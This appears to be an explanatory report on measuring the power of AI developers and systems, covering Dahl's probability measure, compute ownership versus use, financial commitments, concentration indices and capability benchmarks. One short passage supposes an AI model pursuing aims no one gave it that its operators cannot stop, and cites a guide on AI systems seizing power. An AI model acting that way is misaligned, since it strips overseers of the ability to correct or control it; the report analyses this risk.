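# Measuring how much real-world power an AI system or developer holds

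## What power means and what a measure of it must capture

Power is an actor's ability to bring about outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Since at least the 1950s, political scientists have tried to quantify the power of senators, city governments and states. The same problem now arises for AI systems, the companies that train the most capable models, and the people who run those companies. There is no agreed unit of power. Money, chips, board votes and lobbying victories are all relevant, but the same company can rank near the top on one of these measures and near the bottom on another.

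Measuring a developer's power by the compute it uses can give a very different result from measuring it by the compute it owns. Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses a great deal of it but owns almost none. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts the electric power of OpenAI's data centres into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the rated 8-bit arithmetic speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has depended almost entirely on a few very large technology companies for access to compute, though it reportedly wants to invest in its own.

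A regulator who counts chips in use would watch OpenAI, while one who counts chips owned would watch the companies that rent chips to OpenAI. Both counts could be accurate, but whether either reveals anything about power depends on what those companies could make OpenAI do by refusing to renew a contract, and on what concessions OpenAI could get from them because they would hate to lose its business.

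### From Weber to Dahl

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can get its way despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs draw on Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, but they also count getting one's way when nobody resists. This broader definition suits AI companies better, since much of what they want meets no organised opposition.

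Weber's definition gives a researcher little to calculate with. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the American political scientist Robert Dahl, offers a more usable definition. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do". Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all obey, but he has no power over them because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left when it would have gone straight ahead does have power over the drivers.

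Dahl thought that "A has power over B" was, by itself, close to uninformative, and he broke the statement into four dimensions:

- The *base* is everything A could draw on. A US president has patronage and the veto; an AI developer has money, chips and models that other people rely on.
- The *means* are what A does with the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening to withdraw a model from a country.
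- The *scope* is the set of B's choices that A can affect. A developer might sway a regulator's reporting rules and have no effect at all on its fines.
- The *amount* is how far A's action changes the chance that B responds as A wishes.

A base of power has no effect until somebody uses it, and even then it determines little about who holds power over whom. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) illustrates this with an armed sentry who orders three men to halt. The first stops, but he is a trained soldier who would have obeyed an unarmed sentry just as promptly. The second is a saboteur who rushes the gate, and the sentry kills him without obtaining his compliance. The third wants to die and ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot him. If anyone exercises power in that last case, it is the third man. An inventory of weapons would give the same result for all three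 relationships, even though they differ, because the sentry has the same gun each time.

### Putting a number on it

Dahl's amount, which he labelled M after the German *Macht*, is a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance of the response when A acts and p₂ is the chance when A does not. Suppose a regulator drops a proposed rule with probability 0.3 when a company lobbies against it, and with probability 0.1 when the company does not. Then M = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the company lobbied against a hundred such rules, it would expect the regulator to drop thirty, but the regulator would have dropped ten of those anyway, so counting all thirty as the company's wins would overstate its power by half.

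M ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the outcome A wants always happens if A acts and never happens otherwise, and 0 when A's action makes no difference. It is negative when A's action makes the outcome less likely. For example, if lobbying annoyed the regulator so much that it dropped only 5 of every 100 rules instead of 10, M would be −0.05.

The calculation is simple, but the data are hard to get. Nobody can observe the same rule both with and without lobbying, so researchers have to compare different rules, and companies choose which ones to lobby against. Suppose the regulator drops 30% of the rules the company lobbies against, and also drops, for its own reasons, 30% of the minor rules the company ignores. The comparison then gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which shows no influence even though nothing about the company has changed.

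Each value of M also applies to only one kind of action and one kind of response, which limits the comparisons it allows. Dahl could get each of ten students to attend a Friday afternoon exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. Dahl thought no one could say which had more power without first deciding that the two situations were comparable, because no valid method combines scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale. For the same reason, a score of 0.2 over a national safety regulator and a score of 0.2 over a town planning board don't show equal power.

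The account so far leaves out costs. The economist Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that an adequate measure must include both what A gives up to acquire or use its power and what B would lose by refusing. He called the latter the *strength* of A's power. Two companies might each have an M of 0.2 over the same regulator, one through a phone call and the other through a year's campaign that it could not afford to repeat. A company also has stronger power over a regulator that risks losing software its staff depend on than over one that risks a week of bad press, even if both give way equally often. For cases where each side can put pressure on the other, as OpenAI and its cloud suppliers can, Harsanyi derived a separate measure from bargaining theory. Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that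 Dahl went out of his way, in an appendix, to recommend Harsanyi's work before it was published.

### Power without an open dispute

Dahl's best-known application of his approach to power was *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, recorded who proposed the options that won, who vetoed others' proposals and whose own proposals were rejected, and then tabulated the successes and defeats. Different people were most successful in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

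Bachrach and Baratz objected that such a tally covers only the questions that come up for decision. They argued that powerful groups can also confine decision-making to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, institutions and procedures, and called this nondecision-making. It can greatly affect a count of open disputes. Suppose officials draft ten rules that a developer dislikes, shelve six because they expect to lose a fight over them, and publish four. If the developer defeats one of the four, a count of public disputes would include only one win in four, even though the developer got its way on seven of the ten drafts.

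A record of success can also overstate power. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority already likes. Every bill passes, but that is not evidence of the president's power over Congress. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Because of it, a success rate cannot be interpreted without knowing who was adjusting to whom.

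Shelved drafts leave traces in files and memories, but critics still found the idea hard to use. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that it combines covert control by particular people with the general bias of a system, and that it is of little use in empirical research. The criticism has some merit, since a measure of a company's power should include the meeting at which its lobbyist got a draft withdrawn, but perhaps not every habit of government that happens to favour companies.

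Steven Lukes argued in *Power*, first published in 1974, that A can also exercise power over B by shaping what B wants. If people come to see their situation as natural or beneficial, they have no grievance, and the record contains neither a dispute nor a suppressed one. Bachrach and Baratz had conceded that without any sign of conflict, an observer could not tell genuine agreement from enforced agreement, and they suggested leaving that problem to philosophers. Lukes replied that preventing grievances may be the most effective use of power. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI could enable this use of power, because whoever controls the systems through which people get information may be able to shape what those people know and believe.

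People can also be content without power having made them so. In an encyclopedia entry, Lukes (2012) sets out rival explanations of why people do not complain: James Scott's finding that subordinate groups often hide their dissent to survive, and Jon Elster's idea that people limit their desires to what seems feasible. To show that power kept people quiet, a researcher needs an account of what they would have wanted without it, and such accounts are easy to dispute. Lukes drew on a study of why steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, put up with badly polluted air. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed cleaner air would not have led to job losses. If jobs would have been lost, the workers' silence might have been a choice. Lukes later withdrew part of his case, granting that power is a capacity its holder may never use and that it can serve the interests of those subject to it.

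Baldwin argues that these criticisms apply to one way of measuring power, counting proposals and vetoes, and not to Dahl's 1957 concept. The formula supports him, since M = p₁ − p₂ still makes sense when the response is "the regulator publishes no rule" or "voters do not ask for one". But when officials shelve a draft because they anticipate the company's reaction, the company has done nothing, so there is no action to compare with inaction. Dahl fixed this in 1976 by basing the definition on A's preferences instead, so that the comparison is between a company that wants the rule dead and one that does not care. The remaining problem is evidence, which is harder to get for shelved drafts than for open votes, and hardest to get for wishes that never formed.

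### Whose power, and how much of the whole

Saying "the company lobbies" treats the company as a single actor, which is often a mistake. Dahl describes an XYZ Corporation whose president announces policies and gets instant compliance from his top officials. Investigation shows that the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to him beforehand. The corporation's power over its customers and particular people's power over the corporation are separate quantities, and neither can be inferred from the other.

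Dahl confined his definition to people and groups of people, so treating an AI system as a holder of power extends it. The extension makes sense when outcomes follow the system's aims and nobody else's. A model that pursues an aim no one gave it, and that its operators cannot stop, is an actor, whereas a model that drafts a lobbying letter on instruction is part of the developer's means of exercising power. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, distinguishes AI systems that seize power for themselves from humans who seize it by controlling AI systems, but notes that some of the same dynamics could permit both.

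These holders can gain or lose power separately. Company leaders have always needed the support of boards and senior executives, and Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems could weaken that dependence. The leaders would then become more powerful even if the developer's power in the world stayed the same, and counting the developer's chips would not detect the change.

A measure must also distinguish between levels, shares and concentration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, which is a level, and roughly 25% of the world total, which is a share. Concentration describes how unequally the whole is divided. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures can move in opposite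 directions. If Google doubled its stock while the world's tripled, its level would rise by 100% and its share would fall from 25% to about 17%. Concentration could rise or fall, depending on who bought the rest. All three describe compute, which is a power base, and the power it gives its owners also depends on how they behave, since five owners have less hold over customers who rent compute if they compete than if they act together.

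### Tests for a measure

Dahl found his own definition of power hard to apply when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They needed a record of what each senator did before a vote, but none existed, so they used the votes themselves. As a result, their ranking could overrate what Dahl called a chameleon, a senator who takes no position, guesses which side will win and votes with it. A chameleon who always guessed correctly would rank at the very top without influencing anyone.

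The study suggests two tests for any measure of power. The first is whether it tracks influence or only the resources and outcomes that tend to accompany influence. The senators' votes failed this test, as does the sentry's gun. The second is whether data exist for the actors in question, and often enough to show change. Dahl thought even the Senate's unusually public records could not supply what his definition required. He still found the definition useful, because comparing a defective measure with it shows how the measure is defective.

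A measure of power should also be hard for the actor to game. Dahl's chameleon needed no intent to deceive, but a company that knows how others score it has good reason to mislead them. If the score counts chips owned, the company can rent chips instead to appear less powerful. If it counts lobbying victories, the company can appear stronger by endorsing bills that are certain to pass, or weaker by loudly opposing a few whose passage it doesn't much mind.

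## Counting money and computing power

Money and compute are the easiest sources of power to count, because listed companies publish accounts and most of the world's AI chips come from a few suppliers whose sales researchers can estimate. The counts are still easy to misread. Revenue, cash and spending commitments to suppliers mean different things for a developer's power, as do owned and rented chips.

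### Revenue, cash and market value

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That much revenue means that many organisations use Claude, but it doesn't show what they would do without it. A customer that could switch to a rival in a week pays the same price as one that would have to rebuild its software. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, which suggests that some customers may have had alternatives.

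Reported revenue also depends on bookkeeping. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through these services as revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, counted only its 20% share of such sales. OpenAI estimated that OpenAI's method would have reduced Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in early 2026 by about $8 billion.

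Profit is a worse guide than revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, and that close to half of its costs were payments to Microsoft. But OpenAI probably used more compute that year than any other developer, because investors were willing to cover the loss. Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is even less informative. Most of it was an accounting charge that arose because investors valued the company more highly, which raised the value of its convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares).

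Cash is the most flexible of these bases because it can pay for chips, researchers or lobbyists. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September 2026, including a credit line. It raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, is mostly a forecast. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). About $260 billion of market value disappeared within hours, although Anthropic's models, staff and contracts had not changed. The company could not have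 spent the $2 trillion, which belonged to its shareholders, but a high share price does make it cheaper to raise cash or to pay staff in shares. A private company's valuation can also be out of date. The $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) dates from a funding round in March.

The largest cloud companies spend far more than the AI labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that worldwide capital spending on AI was close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output, and that it was consuming most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, mostly to rent chips, whereas the cloud companies own the chips they buy.

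### When a commitment is a dependence

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. This sum is a sign of how much compute the company will command, but it is a debt as well as an asset. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030. Spread over the 17 quarters from October 2026, that averages about $26 billion a quarter, or about 1.5 times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

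Anthropic must pay much of this whatever happens. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven compute contracts worth $630 billion, of which $441 billion (70%) was non-cancellable. By contrast, the company warned investors that its customers mostly pay for what they use and that many have no long-term contract. The headline total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

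If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $17 billion a quarter, it would fall about $9 billion short of the average quarterly bill, before paying salaries. The cash and credit the company had in September would cover that gap for almost four years. After that it would have to ask suppliers for easier terms or investors for more money, and either could demand something in exchange. A developer with the same commitments and a tenth of the cash would reach that point within five months. The size of a commitment is therefore a poor measure of dependence unless it is compared with the cash and revenue available to meet it.

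A long-term commitment to buy compute can also save a developer money. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter mainly on compute bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Suppose a developer has reserved chips at $2 an hour. If the market price rises to $2.60, the developer saves 60 cents an hour compared with a rival that waited, but if the price falls to $1.20, it overpays by 80 cents an hour and cannot leave the contract. Prices rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, so the contracts looked good then, but most of the payments are due years later, and prices could fall before that.

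A contract that is easy to leave gives a developer less secure access to computing power. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for compute, chiefly at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could stop paying within three months, but SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, could take the chips back just as quickly.

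### Who owns the chips

Counting chips can confuse the roles of owner and user, which are separate in the Colossus deal. SpaceX owns the chips, so it can sell them or choose the next tenant. Anthropic rents them, so it decides what they compute while the contract lasts. A third role is the operator, the company that runs the building and can physically switch the machines off. Google fills all three roles when it trains a model in its own data centre. Anthropic has started to split them differently. According to Tully, it will in some cases buy the chips for dedicated data centres that other companies operate. It would then own the chips but still depend on the operator.

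Epoch AI estimates the ownership and use of AI chips separately. For ownership, it first estimates chip sales by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. Finally, it assigns the chips to companies using corporate disclosures and reports of large purchases.

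Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range of plausible values. It draws a value at random from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The headline figure is the median result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

By this method, buyers worldwide had acquired chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The five largest owners, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the total. Google held a quarter, mostly its own TPUs, and Meta held roughly 10%. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the figures because Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that rents them out.

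Epoch AI generally counts a data centre as "owned" by the technology company behind it, even if outside investors hold part of it or lenders have a claim on it. It also counts chips when the seller records the revenue, which can be months before anyone installs them. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

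### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents

Estimating use is harder, since developers rarely disclose what chips they have. OpenAI has at least disclosed how much electric power its computing capacity can draw. Epoch AI turns that into H100-equivalents as follows:

1. OpenAI gave a figure of 1.9 gigawatts, or 1,900 megawatts, for the end of 2025. It appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so Epoch AI allows for an error of up to 50 megawatts either way.
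2. The figure could refer to the computing equipment alone or to whole data centres, including their cooling. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance. For the other 10%, it divides by a factor that usually lies between 1.1 and 1.7.
3. OpenAI's own total could be slightly off, so Epoch AI applies a further correction with a median of 1.04. The median estimate for the computing equipment is now 1,950 megawatts.
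4. Epoch AI divides this power among generations of Nvidia chips. It assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier.
5. It divides each generation's power by the power needed per chip, including a share of the surrounding equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.
6. Adding up the generations gives a median of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

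The fourth step matters a great deal because two developers with the same electricity supply can have very different amounts of compute, depending on which chips they use. A megawatt of H100s provides about 690 H100-equivalents, and a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would therefore provide about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it had only H100s, and about 2.4 million if it had only GB200s.

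Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the annual rate of spending at the end of the year and divided it by the price of renting one H100-equivalent for a year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, for example, Epoch AI estimated spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year. At $1.95 an hour, renting one H100-equivalent for a year costs about $17,000, so that spending would pay for about 209,000 of them.

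For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million, with an interval from 1.14 million to 2.41 million. That is within 6% of the estimate from power, which starts from different evidence. The two estimates were further apart a year earlier, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, while converting a year's spending into capacity on one date takes more assumptions.

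### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers. The last column shows each developer's share of the five's combined total, based on the medians.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
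| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is too small to rely on. Epoch AI reached the DeepMind figure by estimating that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, that 69% of them were running, and that DeepMind used 46% of those. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, but the share of each half that supports DeepMind is largely guesswork. Epoch AI also estimated the share of Meta's chips that go to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and it calls that estimate "vibe-sy".

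The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. As a rival, OpenAI has reasons to skew that number. The 1.4 gigawatts is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. A large campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

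SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published details of its data centres. Even so, its median is 615,000 in the table but 635,000 in Epoch AI's documentation. Chinese developers are missing. Epoch AI says in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that it began with the American industry because it knows that industry better.

### Compute a developer cannot reassign

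The table also leaves open whether OpenAI's compute should include chips that run its models but are controlled by Microsoft. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service, the model runs on these chips, and OpenAI can't take them away from customers to train its next model.

Epoch AI has not settled whether a developer's total should include the compute that cloud companies use to sell its models, and for now it follows each company's accounts. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to sell Claude, so its total includes that compute, which was roughly 10% of the whole in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used, so its total probably leaves it out. Including the Microsoft chips that ran OpenAI models might have raised OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

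As a result, the table treats the two developers differently, which makes the gap between them look smaller. OpenAI's median is 46% above Anthropic's as published. If both totals left out compute the developer can't reassign, Anthropic's would fall to about 1.07 million and OpenAI's lead would grow to 63%. If both included it, OpenAI's could rise to about 2.18 million, a lead of 83%.

The right rule depends on the scope of power being measured. Only compute that a developer can reassign helps it to train a better model or to favour one customer over another. Compute that a cloud partner controls still spreads the developer's models, along with any influence they have on users, but it doesn't necessarily bring the developer money. Since renegotiating its contract with Microsoft in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

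### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the *top-k share*, the combined share of the k largest actors. Among the five developers, the top-1 share is 28%, the top-2 share 54% and the top-3 share 74%. The cloud companies' 71% of chip ownership is a top-5 share.

A top-k share is easy to calculate because it needs data only on the leaders and the total, but it ignores how the leaders' portion is divided among them. The top-5 share would be 71% whether five companies held about 14% each or one held 60% and the other four held less than 3% each.

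The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, or HHI, does respond to that difference. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one actor's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal companies score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Squaring gives the largest actors extra weight, which is one reason competition authorities use the index to screen mergers. In the example above, the even split contributes about 1,000 points and the lopsided one about 3,600.

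For Epoch AI's five developers:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same score, here about 4.5, so the five developers are close to an even split. Uncertainty about any one developer's compute changes the index little. For example, if DeepMind's compute were anywhere in its 90% interval and the other medians were correct, the index would stay between about 2,200 and 2,450.

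### What counts as the whole

Changing the denominator has a much larger effect. The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. Out of the 16 million in operation worldwide, that is 38%, and OpenAI's share falls from 28% to 11%. The five now contribute only about 325 points to the index:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

With a world total of 20 million chips, which counts every chip sold, they contribute about 208. With 12 million, the estimate for slower installation, they contribute about 578, though slower installation would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. The contribution is inversely proportional to the square of the world total, so doubling the total cuts the contribution to a quarter.

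These figures leave out the other 62% of compute, so they are not an index for the whole world. The world index would be barely above 325 if thousands of small users shared the rest, and about 4,100 if a single user had it all. If no one else used more than OpenAI, the world index could not exceed about 970.

The index also depends on whether shares are counted by supplier or by owner. Voronoi's *Ranked* breaks down the chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025 by supplier, with Nvidia at 65.5% and Google a distant second. For ownership, the published shares are enough to calculate a minimum value of the index. Five companies hold 71% in total, with Google at about 25%, Meta at about 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sharing the remaining 36%. Those three add the least to the index if their shares are equal, at 12% each, so the five companies together contribute at least about 1,160.

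| What is divided | Largest known share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped in one quarter, by supplier | Nvidia, 65.5% | about 4,800 |
| All chips sold, by owner | Google, about 25% | at least 1,160 |
| Compute used by the five developers | OpenAI, 28% | about 2,200 |
| Compute used worldwide | OpenAI, about 11% | at least 325 |

An analyst can make AI look concentrated by citing the first row or competitive by citing the last. Choosing a row honestly requires deciding which kinds of compute could substitute for each other. The world total includes chips used to recommend videos, place advertisements and run scientific simulations. A study of who could train a leading model should include those chips in the denominator only if their owners could and would move them to that task.

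Some developers could expand their AI laboratories by reassigning chips they already have. At the end of 2025, about half of Meta's working chips ran its recommendation systems. Had Meta given them all to its AI laboratory, the laboratory would have had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the median estimate for OpenAI. But those systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so the move would have been extremely expensive. Harsanyi wanted a measure of power to include this kind of cost, but neither the top-k share nor the HHI does.

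Measuring concentration only among the five developers can also hide growth in their combined share of the world's compute. In 2025, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled while the world's tripled. If all five developers grew at OpenAI's rate for another year and the world total tripled again, their share of the world's operational compute would rise from 38% to 51%, and their contribution to the world index would rise from 325 to 578. The index among the five alone would stay at 2,200, because their shares relative to one another would not change.

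## Comparing what each developer's AI can do

The compute a developer uses is a poor guide to what its models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Some laws use that figure to decide which models to regulate. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the count covers every stage of training, though a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models.

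To judge a developer's power, a regulator also has to measure directly what the developer's AI can do. The most important abilities are *strategic capabilities*, which can shift the balance of power between companies or states. Examples include finding software flaws and automating research.

### A register of capabilities

Measuring each developer's share of strategic capabilities means listing the capabilities, finding out which developers have each one, and recording how long the others take to match the first to have it. Every capability on the list needs a definition that an evaluator can test, such as "finds a flaw in at least half of fifty chosen programs" rather than "good at finding software flaws".

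One simple way to turn the register into a number is to give each capability a value of one and split that value equally among the developers that have it. Suppose the list has four capabilities. Developer A alone has the first, A and B have the second, and A, B, C and D all have the other two. A's share is then:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 50%

B has 25%, and C and D have 12.5% each. These shares depend on how much weight each capability gets. If the first capability counted three times as much as each of the others, A's share would rise to 67%.

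Finding out who has a capability is harder than the arithmetic, because developers can keep it to themselves. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A register based on developers' announcements would have gone from no holders to two that day, although both companies already had the capability. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell which was first or whether the two discoveries are equally serious. A third developer could have the same capability and have said nothing. But secrecy didn't make the capability exclusive to either company, because each developed it independently.

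### Points, months and thresholds

A developer's advantage in a capability can be measured in three ways. The *score gap* is the leader's test score minus the next developer's. The *lead* is how many months the next developer needs to reach the leader's current score. The *threshold count* is the number of developers whose models pass a fixed level, and a low count means few others share the capability.

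In the invented example below, three developers each lead in one capability. Tests score each capability from 0 to 100, and the threshold is 60.

| Developer | Leads in | Its score | Scores of the other two | Score gap | Lead | Developers past 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persuasion | 90 | 78 and 70 | 12 points | 4 months | 3 |
| B | Automating research | 70 | 64 and 55 | 6 points | 12 months | 2 |
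| C | Finding software flaws | 61 | 58 and 50 | 3 points | 6 months | 1 |

A ranks first by score gap, B by length of lead, and C by threshold count. A's large gap won't last because its closest rival gains three points a month, while the closest rivals of B and C gain only half a point a month. C is barely ahead of its closest rival, but it is the only developer past the threshold.

The best form of comparison depends on how the capability produces power. A score gap suits an ability that becomes more useful as it improves, provided a point means about the same everywhere on the scale. The lead matters if the developer needs time to exploit its advantage, for example by using research automation to build a stronger model. A threshold count suits an ability that either works or doesn't, such as breaking a particular code.

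### What an average score hides

Reports often compare developers by averaging their models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but an average can hide the one difference that matters. Suppose two models both score 90 on nine benchmarks, but on a tenth, which covers software flaws, one scores 60 and the other 20. Their averages are 87 and 83, so a 40-point difference in a strategic capability becomes a four-point difference in the average.

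Older tests also stop distinguishing between the best models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Two models near that limit could differ greatly in ability and still get almost the same score.

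Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the value of a single test question as:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here d is how well the question separates the leading models, θ is its difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, so questions that all the leading models get right, or all get wrong, are of little use. The last term, z, measures from 0 to 1 how predictable the question has become because it leaked into training data or developers tuned their models to that kind of test. As models improve, the useful questions are increasingly the hardest ones, which only scarce and expensive experts can write.

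The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, reduces the problem of saturated tests by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and k sets how steeply scores rise with ability. If a model's ability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is close to 100%, and further improvement hardly changes it. Differences between such models then show up mainly on harder benchmarks. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the method can estimate a model's ability from any subset of the benchmarks, so not every model has to be tested on every benchmark.

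The estimates still have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a rival two points behind might not actually be behind. Anthropic's version, AECI, adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the notes page titled *Epoch AI*, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Converting points into months adds more uncertainty. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, compared two of Anthropic's internal models with public models of the same date and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points. That is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, or six weeks at half that pace.

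Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use a different measure, pretraining loss, to set common limits on how fast they advance. It measures how well a model can predict and compress text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures:

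| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

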